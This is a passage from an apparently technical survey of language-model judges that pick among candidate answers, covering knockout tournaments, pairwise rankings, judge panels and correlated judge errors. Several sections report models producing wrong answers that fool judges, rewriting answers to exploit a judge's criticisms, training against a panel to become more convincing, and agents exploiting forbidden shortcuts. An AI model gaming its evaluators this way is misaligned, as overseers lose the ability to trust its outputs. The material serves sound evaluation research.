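Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Zhou ran all 1,920 programs on hidden unit tests to find out which ones worked. The same small model accepted or rejected each program individually, without seeing the tests. The selector then picked at random among the accepted programs.

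With one program per problem, the judge accepted about 47% of programs and 27% passed the tests, a judge–truth gap of 0.20. When one program was selected from 16, the judge accepted about 88% of the selected programs but only 29% passed, a gap of 0.588. Repeats with newly generated programs gave a similar average gap of 0.547.

Part of this growth follows from the selection rule. A larger pool is more likely to contain at least one program that the judge accepts, so the acceptance rate of the selected programs would rise even if the verdicts were unrelated to correctness. The pass rate is more informative, and it rose by two percentage points with 16 times as many programs.

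The judge had some ability to tell working programs from faulty ones. In a separate check of single programs, the same model accepted about 88% of the working ones and 45% of the faulty ones. It may have been better at telling easy problems from hard ones than at telling good programs from bad ones for the same problem, as GPT-5 was on Landesberg's prompts. Many pools may also have contained only faulty programs, or only working ones, so the judge's choice could not have changed the result.

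This judge was pointwise, so it never compared two programs. The experiment shows that a weak judge can waste the benefit of a larger pool, but not whether the same model would have noticed more faults with two programs side by side. The random pick among accepted programs also limits the harm, whereas a tournament can single out the most overrated program.

### Other judges on the same programs

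Zhou gave the same 1,920 programs to other judges, and gave some of those judges both a strict and a lenient instruction. A negative gap means the judge accepted fewer of the selected programs than passed.

| Judge | Gap with 16 programs, strict | Gap with 16 programs, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.522 | 0.637 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.106 | 0.722 |
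| Ministral-3-8B | −0.094 | 0.155 |

Llama's gap moved by more than 0.8 although the programs stayed the same. The instruction mostly changed how easily Llama accepted a program. A pairwise judge has no such acceptance threshold, so this error would largely cancel in a tournament. But Llama could hardly tell working programs from faulty ones under either instruction. It accepted 10% of the working programs and none of the faulty ones when strict, and 97% and 92% when lenient. If those separate verdicts decided a match, a working program would beat a faulty one 55% of the time at best.

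Zhou also had the Qwen judges commit to a sketch of their own algorithm before scoring. This cut the gap for the 8B judge from 0.378 to 0.227. The 14B judge's gap was almost the same, at 0.225. For the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 0.588 to 0.637. Requiring a complete, runnable program instead of a sketch produced a similar pattern.

Committing first reduced the 8B judge's gap on single programs to zero, but a gap of 0.227 reappeared when the judge chose among 16 programs. A judge can be right on average about a model's output and still overrate the answers it selects. A smaller gap doesn't guarantee better winners either, as Llama's strict verdicts show.

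The gap also grew on competition mathematics, reaching 0.348 when Ministral-3-8B judged its own 16 solutions to each of 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). That figure is rough because nearly a third of the solutions had no readable final answer.

### Knockouts judged on separate criteria

Guan and Du provide the strongest evidence on the other side. In each match of their knockouts, the judge votes separately on five criteria. For mathematics problems, the criteria are handling of units, overall quality and clarity, mistakes, domain knowledge, and edge cases. For other tasks, logical soundness and factual accuracy replace some of these. The judge may express no preference on a criterion, and the candidate with more votes advances, even if the count is only one to zero.

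The experiments include two controls that separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of comparing answers. One keeps the five criteria but judges each candidate alone and selects the one with the most approvals. The other keeps the knockout format but asks five times per match which solution is better in general. The table gives accuracy in percent with eight candidates.

| Answers and problems | Majority vote | Five criteria, judged alone | Knockout, general question | Knockout, five criteria |
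|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIME | 96.67 | 96.67 | 95.33 | 98.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | 50.54 | 50.54 | 49.46 | 54.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 48.00 | 46.33 | 43.33 | 49.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, legal chess moves | 99.00 | 97.33 | 96.67 | 98.67 |
| GPT-5.2, AIME | 66.00 | 78.00 | 69.33 | 82.67 |
| GPT-5.2, HMMT | 26.88 | 36.56 | 31.18 | 39.78 |
| GPT-5.2, Humanity's Last Exam | 12.00 | 12.67 | 11.00 | 15.00 |
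| GPT-5.2, legal chess moves | 52.67 | 62.00 | 61.67 | 70.00 |

The knockout with five criteria beat every alternative in all but one row, where majority voting was ahead by one problem. Its lead over the same criteria without comparison was statistically clear in five of these eight rows. The exceptions were both sets of HMMT problems and Gemini's AIME solutions, where there was little room for improvement.

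The controls suggest that the criteria mattered more than the knockout. In all eight rows, judging candidates individually on five criteria did better than comparing them on one general question, though in two rows the margin was only one problem. Adding comparison to the criteria improved accuracy further. On AIME, GPT-5.2 scored 66% with a majority vote, 78% with criteria alone, and 82.67% with criteria and comparison.

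For Gemini's answers, the general-question knockout did worse than a majority vote on all four sets of problems. A majority vote only counts final answers, so it needs no judge calls.

On the chess tasks, Guan and Du report that a single GPT-5.2 answer named a legal move 57.33% of the time. With one general question per match, the knockout raised this only to 59.33%, although 80% of the pools contained a legal move. For Gemini, the single sample and the knockout both scored 96%. By the round-by-round formula, a tournament does no better than a random pick when its judge is right in half of the matches between a correct answer and a wrong one. The general-question judge came close to that on average, perhaps because it was usually right on some problems and usually wrong on others.

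The other chess task asks for the best move. The chess program Stockfish scores the resulting position in pawns, and higher is better. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.378 with a single sample, 1.314 with the knockout using one general question, 1.519 with five such questions, and 1.982 with five criteria. The one-question knockout therefore did slightly worse than no selection. This is suggestive, but the difference is small, and a single forced mate, which counts as 100 pawns, would shift the average over 300 problems by a third of a pawn.

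### Why the criteria help

Guan and Du think that a judge tends to repeat the same error when asked one question five times, but makes different errors when asked five different questions. The small gain from repeating the general question on GPT-5.2's AIME solutions fits this explanation. When Guan and Du removed criteria one at a time, accuracy fell on all the tasks, so no single criterion accounted for most of the gain.

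The wording of the prompts may also contribute. Several direct the judge to look for something specific, such as calculation errors, while a question about which solution is better does not. A verification prompt in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) narrows the task further by having the judge quote a proof sentence by sentence and suggesting that it compare a step with the same step in another solution.

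Criteria can also introduce a bias. One of Guan and Du's criteria is which solution is "more comprehensive and well-explained", which seems likely to favor long answers. They didn't test for a length bias, but in another experiment they added a sixth criterion, conciseness, and gave it three votes. The selected solutions became 13% to 16% shorter on AIME and 8% to 14% shorter on HMMT, and accuracy fell by at most three problems in any setting. Picking correct solutions evidently didn't require picking long ones. A developer who knows that a judge favors long answers could add a similar criterion, but would need to be careful on tasks where the longer answer is often better.

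In another test, Guan and Du let two small models judge their own answers. GPT-5-mini scored 64.67% on AIME with the knockout and 53.33% with a majority vote. Gemini 2.5 Flash named a legal chess move 73% of the time with the knockout and 62.67% with a majority vote. On average, these judges improved the selection even though they shared mistakes with the candidates.

When GPT-5-mini judged solutions from the weaker Qwen3-8B, the knockout tournament reached 31.33% on AIME, the best result of any method for that model. But a majority vote over GPT-5-mini's own answers scored 53.33% on the same problems. A developer with access to a much stronger judge would probably do better to have it answer the questions itself.

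### From eight candidates to sixteen

Guan and Du repeated their experiments with every pool size from 1 to 16 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Accuracy rose with pool size, and in some cases the knockout's lead over the other methods also grew. The last column of this table counts the problems where the pool of 16 contained a correct answer but a wrong one won.

| Answers and problems | Correct with 8 | Correct with 16 | Correct answer available but not selected |
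|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIME | 98.0% | 99.3% | 0 of 149 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | 54.8% | 59.1% | 6 of 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 49.7% | 52.0% | 41 of 197 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, legal chess moves | 98.7% | 99.7% | 0 of 299 |
| GPT-5.2, AIME | 82.7% | 85.3% | 2 of 130 |
| GPT-5.2, HMMT | 39.8% | 41.9% | 1 of 40 |
| GPT-5.2, Humanity's Last Exam | 15.0% | 15.3% | 38 of 84 |
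| GPT-5.2, legal chess moves | 70.0% | 72.3% | 26 of 243 |

Doubling the pool gained between one and seven problems in each row. Each gain is too small to mean much alone, but all eight rows improved. The models of pool growth produce this result when deceptive answers are rare or when the judge is noisy enough to keep them from winning every match.

On GPT-5.2's legal chess moves, accuracy was 70.0% with eight candidates, and the knockout missed an available correct answer on 30 of 240 problems. With 16 candidates, accuracy was 72.3%, and it missed 26 of 243. If deceptive answers had been common, misses should have increased with the larger pool.

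The knockout was weakest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. When GPT-5.2's pool contained a correct answer, the knockout failed to select it 45% of the time. Guan and Du used only multiple-choice questions from the exam, so some of the "correct" candidates may have been lucky guesses with poor reasoning, which a careful judge could reasonably reject. Others may have lost because the judge, GPT-5-mini, lacked knowledge of the subject.

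Guan and Du read through the failures and found two recurring causes. Some votes were narrow and went the wrong way, and some correct candidates met a strong opponent early. A strongly deceptive answer would more often win by a clear margin, so their findings suggest close calls more than strong deception. Their reading was informal and did not include counts.

The bracket draw had a modest effect. Guan and Du redrew the bracket five times for each problem, and GPT-5.2's accuracy on HMMT ranged from 36.56% to 40.86%. The lower figure equals the accuracy from judging each candidate separately on the same criteria, so an unlucky draw could eliminate the benefit of comparing candidates. They also tried double elimination, in which a candidate drops out after its second loss. It raised accuracy on legal chess moves from 70% to 72.33% but lowered the average score for best moves from 1.982 to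 1.905.

Their judges' preferences were consistent in 89% to 98% of triples. This is weak evidence that the judges chose well, because a judge that tossed a coin for every pair would score 75% and one that always preferred the longer answer would score 100%.

### Twenty programs and a Bradley–Terry ranking

*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested a pairwise judge on programming, the kind of task where Zhou's pointwise judge failed. The new judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also far stronger. It wrote 20 programs for each of 192 contest problems and then judged them, and hidden tests determined which programs were correct.

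The judge compared each program with four others chosen at random, each time naming the one more likely to pass or declaring a tie. The system ranked the programs by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these verdicts. It then discarded the bottom quarter, kept the top quarter unchanged, and also had the model write revised versions of the top three quarters based on the judge's criticisms. After three such rounds, the system chose a winner using ten comparisons per program. The procedure took about 285 model calls per problem.

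The researchers first tested the judge on 500 pairs of programs, each with one working and one faulty program. It picked the working one in 86.2% of the pairs. When it judged the programs separately, they report an accuracy of 59.2%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the second counts a pair as correct only if the judge accepted the working program and rejected the faulty one. The judge accepted 96.4% of the working programs and 37.8% of the faulty ones. If these separate verdicts decided each match, with a coin toss when both programs got the same verdict, the working program would win 79% of the time. Comparing the programs directly is still more accurate, but by about 7 points instead of 27.

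The 500 pairs also underrepresent hard problems, where correct answers are rare and selection matters most. A problem with ten working programs among 20 gives 100 possible pairs of one working and one failing program, while a problem with only one working program gives 19. The sample therefore leans towards problems that the model solves about half the time.

On the 64 hardest problems, a single program passed 11% of the time, and half of the first pools contained a working program. Before any rewriting, the top-ranked program passed on 23% of the problems. Selection therefore doubled the success rate but still missed a working program on more than half of the problems that had one. On problems of medium difficulty, where every pool contained a working program, the top-ranked program passed 95% of the time, compared with 76% for a single sample.

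A pointwise selector did slightly better than the pairwise ranking on the same hard pools. Zhou, Chai and colleagues had the judge accept or reject each program 14 times and picked the one with the most acceptances. This method succeeded on 26% of the problems, only about two problems more than the pairwise ranking, and used 280 judge calls per problem compared with 40. The comparison doesn't show that the pairwise ranking was more accurate, only that it needed fewer calls.

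The results at the end of the process are better evidence for comparison. After three rounds of rewriting, 36% of the programs for the hard problems worked, and the top-ranked program solved 50% of the problems. In a rival procedure, the model revised each program alone for six rounds, then judged each one separately eight times. Of those programs, 33% worked, and the selected program solved 41% of the problems. The researchers attribute the nine-point difference to selection. Some of it could also come from the pools, since the two procedures rewrote the programs differently and may have spread the working ones over different numbers of problems.

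### When repeated selection made the winner worse

The same system did less well on 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It started with 12 answers per question and went through two rounds of comparison and rewriting. The share of questions on which the top-ranked answer was correct fell from 58.5% to 54.3%, even though the accuracy of a majority vote rose by 3.1 points and the average accuracy of the answers didn't fall.

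The judge's favorite answer therefore got worse even though the pool did not. This resembles reward hacking more closely than anything in Guan and Du's results. Rewriting probably matters, because the model receives the judge's criticisms and can adapt its next answer to them. This is more likely to exploit the judge's weaknesses than sampling more answers is.

The losses were mainly in subjects where answers are hard to check. Accuracy rose from 56% to 61% on 34 mathematics questions and from 33% to 50% on six physics questions. It fell from 75% to 50% on eight humanities and social science questions, a difference of two questions, and from 70% to 40% on a mixed group of ten others. Zhou, Chai and colleagues conclude that selection helps when the judge can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and does harm otherwise. That pattern is plausible, but the two groups in which accuracy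 fell are small.

### One flawed rival or several

A judge that does well on single pairs may still struggle to pick the best of several candidates. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Time to REFLECT* with research agents, which are language models that search for information over many steps and then write a report. They had a language model insert into records of such work one fault at a time, such as an invented finding or a citation that didn't support the claim. Two people checked each altered version. The judges then scored the original and the altered versions separately.

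Even with a single rival, the best judge scored the original higher in only 45.7% of cases for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for faults in search tool use, and 47.5% for faults in the final report. Ties counted as failures, which helps explain how a judge could score below 50%.

Accuracy fell when the original had to outscore four to seven flawed versions at once. The fall was larger for records of the agents' work than for finished reports, which are shorter and easier to compare. Some decline is unavoidable, since a judge that gave random scores without ties would rank the original first in 50% of cases against one rival and in 17% against five. Accuracy on single pairs therefore overstates how well the judge selects from a larger group, but the result doesn't mean that the judge became less reliable as the group grew.

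GPT-5.4 detected 37.1% of the faults in reasoning when it scored the whole record and 55.7% when it scored individual steps. This supports Guan and Du's finding that a judge does better when its task directs it to a particular part of an answer. But all these judges gave separate scores instead of comparing answers, and the flawed versions were deliberate edits, so the study doesn't measure how often a model's own samples would fool a pairwise judge.

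### Pools of forty and more

Zhou, Chai and colleagues also ran a small test with larger pools. They chose ten hard problems, generated 40 programs for each, and had the judge compare all 780 pairs per problem. They could then use the stored verdicts to simulate many smaller tournaments and study how best to divide a fixed number of calls between writing programs and comparing them.

The best pool size grew roughly as the number of calls to the power of 0.6, so with four times as many calls, the best pool was about 2.3 times as large. With 120 calls, the best choice was 20 programs with ten comparisons each. Within this range, larger pools were worthwhile as long as the number of comparisons grew with them. On the ten problems tested, between 5% and 20% of the first programs worked, so the test leaves out the problems on which correct answers are rarest.

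*V₁* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that comparing answers is a more robust basis for selection than scoring them. Its tournament uses extra comparisons on the pairs that are hardest to separate. *Joint Consistency* (2026) describes a knockout that only pairs candidates with different final answers. Both methods save judge calls on matches with little at stake. Neither helps when the judge firmly prefers a wrong answer, because such a match doesn't look close enough to get extra comparisons, and its final answers differ, so the knockout can still include it.

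*From What to Why* (2025) describes a system that recommends conditions for chemical reactions. It starts with 5,000 candidates and pairs them at random, and a panel of language-model agents votes on each pair until 50 remain. The paper's stated reason for using comparisons is that absolute scores are hard to calibrate across very different sets of conditions. Keeping 50 candidates is safer than keeping one, because a single overrated candidate can take only one of the places. But if 1% of the entrants shared a flaw that the panel liked and won 80% of their matches against the rest, they would make up about 15% of the survivors after six rounds.

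### How often does a deceptive answer win?

None of the four main experiments (Zhou; Guan and Du; Zhou, Chai and colleagues; Wang, He and colleagues) counts how many tournaments a deceptive answer wins as the pool grows. Zhou tracks wrong winners across pool sizes, but uses a pointwise judge, which scores each answer separately instead of comparing pairs. Guan and Du run pairwise knockouts, but their count of missed correct answers doesn't distinguish losses due to bad luck from losses due to deception.

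More judge calls per match would reduce losses caused by bad luck but make a deceptive answer more certain to win. A developer could tell which caused a loss by replaying the match several times with the answers in both orders.

The 780 comparisons per problem in the *OpenDeepThink* test are nearly enough to measure how often a faulty program wins at different pool sizes. The tests show which programs work, and the stored verdicts show which faulty programs beat most of the working ones. Researchers could then simulate tournaments with 5, 10, 20 and 40 programs and count how often one of those faulty programs wins. Each pair was judged only once, so the matches that decide the result would need to be repeated to remove noise.

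Small pools are poorly suited to detecting rare deception. If one sample in 200 is deceptive, a pool of 16 has only an 8% chance of containing a deceptive answer, so an experiment on 100 problems would have about eight such pools. With 200 candidates per problem, the chance rises to 63%. Results could therefore improve steadily up to 16 candidates and still decline seriously in larger pools.

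## Does rotating or combining judges help?

A wrong answer that wins because one judge overrates it might lose in front of another. A tournament can use several judges in four ways:

- Rotation by round: one judge decides every match in the first round, another decides the second round, and so on.
- Random judge: the program draws one judge from a list for each match.
- Panel: several judges vote on every match, and the majority decides.
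- Separate final judge: one judge decides the early rounds, and another that has taken no part so far decides the final.

A panel of three needs three times as many calls as a single judge. The other designs need no extra calls.

*AgentTune* (2026), a system for training language models to use tools, randomly varies the judge's prompt so that the model can't learn to satisfy one fixed prompt. A tournament doesn't get this benefit because its candidates already exist when judging starts, so changing judges helps only if they make different mistakes.

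### A wrong answer that one judge overrates

Suppose a wrong answer beats correct rivals with probability 0.9 under judge A and 0.3 under judges B and C, and it meets a correct rival in each of the four rounds of a 16-answer knockout. If A judges every match, the wrong answer survives all four rounds with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. If one of the three judges is drawn at random for each match, its average chance of winning a match is 0.5, and it survives about 6% of the time. If all three judges vote on every match and err independently, it wins a majority in 46.8% of matches and survives about 5% of the time.

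The table also shows what happens if B, or both B and C, overrate the answer as much as A does.

| Design | Only A overrates it | A and B overrate it | All three overrate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in every match | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Rotation by round (A, B, C, A) | 7% | 22% | 66% |
| Random judge for each match | 6% | 24% | 66% |
| Panel of three | 5% | 56% | 89% |
| A, then C in the final | 22% | 22% | 66% |

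A three-judge panel amplifies the majority's preference, which helps when two of the judges detect a mistake in an answer but hurts when only one does. In that second case, rotating the judges or picking one at random sometimes lets the judge that detects the mistake decide a match alone, which can eliminate the answer.

If all three judges share the weakness, changing judges doesn't help. The panel's 89% assumes that the judges' remaining errors are independent. If the judges always voted alike, it would be 66%, so the panel is never better than A alone when the weakness is shared.

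A separate final judge has only one chance to reject the wrong answer, and it can't bring back a correct one that judge A has already eliminated. Switching to the final judge earlier would help. For example, it could compare the last four candidates in a round-robin, which takes six calls.

### The cost of weaker judges

B and C help in this example because A is wrong. In ordinary matches they may be less accurate than A, and a correct answer also has to win the matches they judge.

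This example uses the same model as before, whose samples are 30% correct, 68% poor and 2% deceptive, but now only judge A overrates the deceptive ones. A picks a correct answer over a poor one 90% of the time, and judges B and C each do so 70% of the time. A also picks a deceptive answer over any other kind 90% of the time, while B and C treat deceptive answers like poor ones. The table shows how often a knockout returns a correct answer.

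| Pool size | A alone | Random judge | Panel of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 66% | 79% |
| 16 | 77% | 77% | 89% |
| 64 | 51% | 90% | 96% |

With eight candidates, the random judge does worse than A alone, because B and C eliminate more correct answers than A's weakness does. With 64 candidates, the pool usually contains an answer that A overrates, so the weaker judges are well worth including. The panel results are optimistic because they assume independent errors. If B and C shared A's weakness, overrated answers would win 48% of 64-candidate tournaments with a random judge, the same as with A alone, and 66% with the panel.

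Adding judges often fails to help. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 1,000 answer pairs from RewardBench, the panel's majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time. In another test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the panel more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, although Gemini was about as accurate as the average member. Its errors largely repeated those of Claude and GPT-4o, so its vote gave their shared mistakes extra weight.

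Kohli needed the correct answers to identify the best judge, and a developer may not have them. On the sentence task, the panel's accuracy of 72.0% was close to the best judge's 71.8% and above the nine judges' average of 67.5%. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who can't tell which judge is best. Pat Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that panels of smaller models did better than single large judges. Their results may be more favorable than Kohli's because, according to Kohli, they compared the panels with the average judge.

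### How many judges is a panel worth?

Voting cancels mistakes only if the judges make them on different answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of judges:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

A panel of J judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. This equals J when ρ is 0 and one when ρ is 1. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise the number above 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here.

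The formula comes from survey statistics. Afrin and Shihab apply it to the error in a panel's average score, while Kohli applies it to right and wrong verdicts. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39 on the sentence task and 0.44 on RewardBench, which made them equivalent to 2.2 and 2.0 independent judges. If they had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time on the sentence task and 99.5% on RewardBench.

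Choosing judges from different companies helped only slightly on the sentence task, where the correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. On RewardBench, the difference was larger, at 0.11. The highest correlation on the sentence task, 0.60, was between judges from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step on that task raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

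Giving better judges more weight didn't solve the problem either. Kohli found that the best stable weighting method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

The choice of judges on a panel still affects the result. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's composition altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel balanced across model families. The judges on a panel can also share a position bias. All nine of Kohli's judges tended to favor the answer shown first on RewardBench, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. Even with several judges, a tournament therefore needs to randomize the order of the answers or have each pair judged in both orders.

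### Overrating in larger pools

Afrin and Shihab also studied best-of-n selection by a panel's average score. If σ is the standard deviation of one judge's errors on answers to the same question, the winner's expected overrating is at most

σ × √(2 × log n / J_eff)

The formula leaves out any error that raises or lowers all the scores for a question equally. The expected loss in quality, compared with the best candidate in the pool, is at most twice the formula's value.

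The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates. With σ = 1 and a single judge, it is 2.0 for eight candidates and 2.9 for 64. With five judges correlated at 0.6, the limits are 1.7 and 2.4.

A larger pool can cancel a panel's advantage. By the same formula, five judges correlated at 0.6 have the same limit with 21 candidates as one judge has with eight. Five independent judges would have that limit with about 33,000 candidates, so correlation removes most of the protection that a panel could offer in large pools.

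The result assumes light-tailed errors. It concerns average scores, and Afrin and Shihab don't prove a similar limit for majority votes in a knockout.

Their tests with real models found a modest benefit from combining judges. Five models scored 32 answers to each of a set of grade-school math problems. A very small model had written the answers, and only 3% were correct. On 120 test problems, the answer with the highest average score was correct 10% of the time, although about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. The five-model panel beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points and reduced overrating. None of the more complex ways of combining the scores picked clearly better answers than the plain average.

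### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

Suppose every judge on a panel gives one answer 8 points and another 6. The judges would give these same scores whether the first answer is really two points better or the answers are equally good and every judge overrates the first by two points.

Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. They write each judge's score as

score = quality + error

and then add any amount h to an answer's quality and subtract h from every judge's error. No score changes, so no calculation that uses only the scores can separate quality from an error that all the judges share. More judges don't help, because h cancels for each of them. The same is true of votes, as it was with a single judge.

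Disagreement reveals only the errors that judges don't share. Suppose that each judge's error has a shared part and a private part, and compare two panels of five:

| Panel | Variance of the shared part | Variance of the private part | Disagreement | Error variance of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges with similar errors | 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| Judges with independent errors | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

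The judges in the panel with independent errors disagree ten times as much, but the error variance of their average is a fifth as large, so a developer who chose the panel with less disagreement would get the worse one.

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening in an experiment. Ten language models judged pairs of one another's answers, and the researchers ranked the models by Elo rating, a score similar to Bradley–Terry that updates after each match. A small network then adjusted the effect of each verdict on the ratings, partly according to how closely the two answers resembled the judge's own answer to the same prompt. The network learned, without human labels, to pull each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten.

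On 100 new prompts, this correction reduced the spread between the judges' ratings by 63% and raised the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. But averaging the judges' uncorrected ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so combining the judges worked better than correcting each one.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed even more closely, but their average correlation with people fell to 0.51, below the uncorrected figure. They call this a "false consensus" and acknowledge that the full method may reinforce a bias that most judges share. The study ranked ten models across many prompts, so it doesn't show how well the method would select one answer to a single question.

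Unanimous verdicts can be wrong too. Kohli's judges all gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 sentence problems, and 9.1% of those verdicts differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge whether AI agents had exploited a forbidden shortcut. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of the agents' runs. People then labeled a small sample of mostly difficult cases. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases (76%). When the judges agreed, they matched it in 18 of 23 (78%), so in this sample their verdicts were barely more accurate when they agreed.

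### Panels against convincing wrong answers

Zhou tested a panel of three judges, Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-3-12B, on the convincing errors from the self-play experiment. The panel accepted an answer only if all three judges did. After training, the judges individually accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers, and the panel accepted 55%, almost as many as Llama alone. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 47%. These figures come from the most favorable of three runs, and the panel's average was 65%.

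The panel also accepted fewer correct answers, only about 64%. If its separate verdicts decided a match, a correct answer would beat a wrong one 54% of the time, compared with 53% for the Qwen judge alone.

The panel helped more on programs from a model without such training, which are a closer guide to an ordinary tournament. Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B individually accepted 45%, 26% and 60% of the faulty programs, and all three accepted 16% of them. That is lower than the strictest judge's 26%, but 2.4 times the rate expected if the judges' errors were independent. Two of the three judges came from the same family, so a more varied panel might have done better.

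Zhou also proves that changing the voting rule can't solve the problem if all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks and nothing else. If each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, and an extra approval never counts against an answer, then the panel is also more likely to accept a more plausible answer, whether it requires one vote, a majority or unanimity. If every judge is almost certain to accept an answer, the panel is too. The proof doesn't cover a judge that commits to its own answer first, because that judge's verdict no longer depends on plausibility alone.

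Training the model against the three-judge panel made its wrong answers more convincing both to the panel and to a judge not used in training. The panel accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 73% after. The separate judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted 56% before and 85% after. Keeping a separate judge for the final therefore doesn't guarantee that it will catch errors the other judges missed, although here the separate judge came from the same family as the trained model.

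### When judges read each other's verdicts

Judges can also discuss a match instead of voting separately. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. In the debate version, a judge scored two answers, a critic who was encouraged to disagree responded, and the judge then kept or revised its verdict. The exchange lasted three rounds.

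The researchers measured bias by changing the prompt and counting how often the verdict stayed the same. They swapped the order of the answers, made one answer longer, claimed that most people preferred one of them, or asked the judge to reason about the task first. When the order was swapped, DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict in 82% of cases without debate and 72% after one round of debate with a copy of itself. When one answer was made longer, consistency fell from 75% to 69%. The drop in consistency appeared with every combination of judge and critic, and further rounds didn't reverse it.

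Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. But some of the change may be noise, because a critic that argues against the first verdict can make the final one less predictable. The measure also counts every changed verdict as a fault, even those that improved because the judge reasoned first.

In another arrangement, a *meta-judge* read several judges' verdicts and either chose one or wrote its own. It was about as consistent as a single judge, usually within two percentage points. Larger panels mainly reduced position bias. On one set of answers, GPT-4o-mini's consistency across answer orders rose from 79% when it judged alone to 85% when it read four verdicts and wrote its own.

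Adding a model modified to remove position bias helped in debates but made little difference to the meta-judge, which didn't give that model's verdicts more weight than the others. Adding one good judge to a panel helps little if the panel has no way to identify which judge is reliable.

These results favor having judges decide independently and then combining their verdicts. The study doesn't measure whether debate helps a correct answer beat a wrong one, which matters more in a tournament than consistency does.

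### The missing test of rotation

No published experiment appears to compare a single judge, rotation by round, a random judge for each match, and a panel in the same tournaments, so the case for rotation rests mainly on calculations like those above.

The closest theoretical result is Chen and colleagues' proof for knockouts, which allows the program to choose a model at random for each call. The guarantee then requires the judges' average chance of picking the correct answer to be above one half for every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer. One judge can fail on a pair if the others make up for it. In the example with A, B and C, the average is exactly one half, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Chen and colleagues also ran experiments that mixed Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but mixing models can improve the candidates as well as the judging, so the results don't isolate the effect of changing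 judges.

Other tournaments vary the order of the answers but not the judge. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), which studies a programming contest for school students, groups programs that behave alike and picks one to represent each group. Each representative meets randomly chosen opponents and appears first in about half of its matches. Such a system could use a different judge for each match without extra calls.

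A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take pools of 16 answers with known correctness and have three judges compare all 120 pairs in both orders, which takes 720 calls per question. They could then simulate every design from the stored verdicts to see whether rotation protects against overrated answers and how many correct answers it loses by using weaker judges. The test would be especially useful on pools where the correct answer is rare, because a lone correct answer has to win under every judge it meets.

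### A check from outside the panel

Agreement among judges can't reveal an error they all share, so a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the judges' opinions. For programs, this can be a set of tests. For other tasks, it can be questions with known answers or a sample of human labels.

Testing judges on questions with known answers can show how many mistakes they have in common. Suppose three judges each pick the wrong answer in 20% of 500 matches between a correct and an incorrect answer. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together in about four matches. If they are wrong together in 40, then two-fifths of each judge's mistakes are common to all three, and neither rotation nor voting will correct those. The test questions should be about as hard as those in the tournament, because shared mistakes may not show up on easy ones.

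Another language model is a doubtful substitute for such evidence. Afrin and Shihab compared two scoring models from different families that they had kept out of the panel. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where a developer would have reached different conclusions about the panel depending on which model they used to check it.

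Even an unbiased check can mislead if it is noisy. When the check underrates an answer by chance, every judge on the panel seems to overrate it, so the noise looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that using two checks with independent errors solves this problem, because only the panel's real errors appear in both comparisons. Pairing exact answers with a separate model is more likely to meet this condition than pairing two similar models. With 80 pairs of answers, their guaranteed limit on the panel's error was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would require about 100,000.

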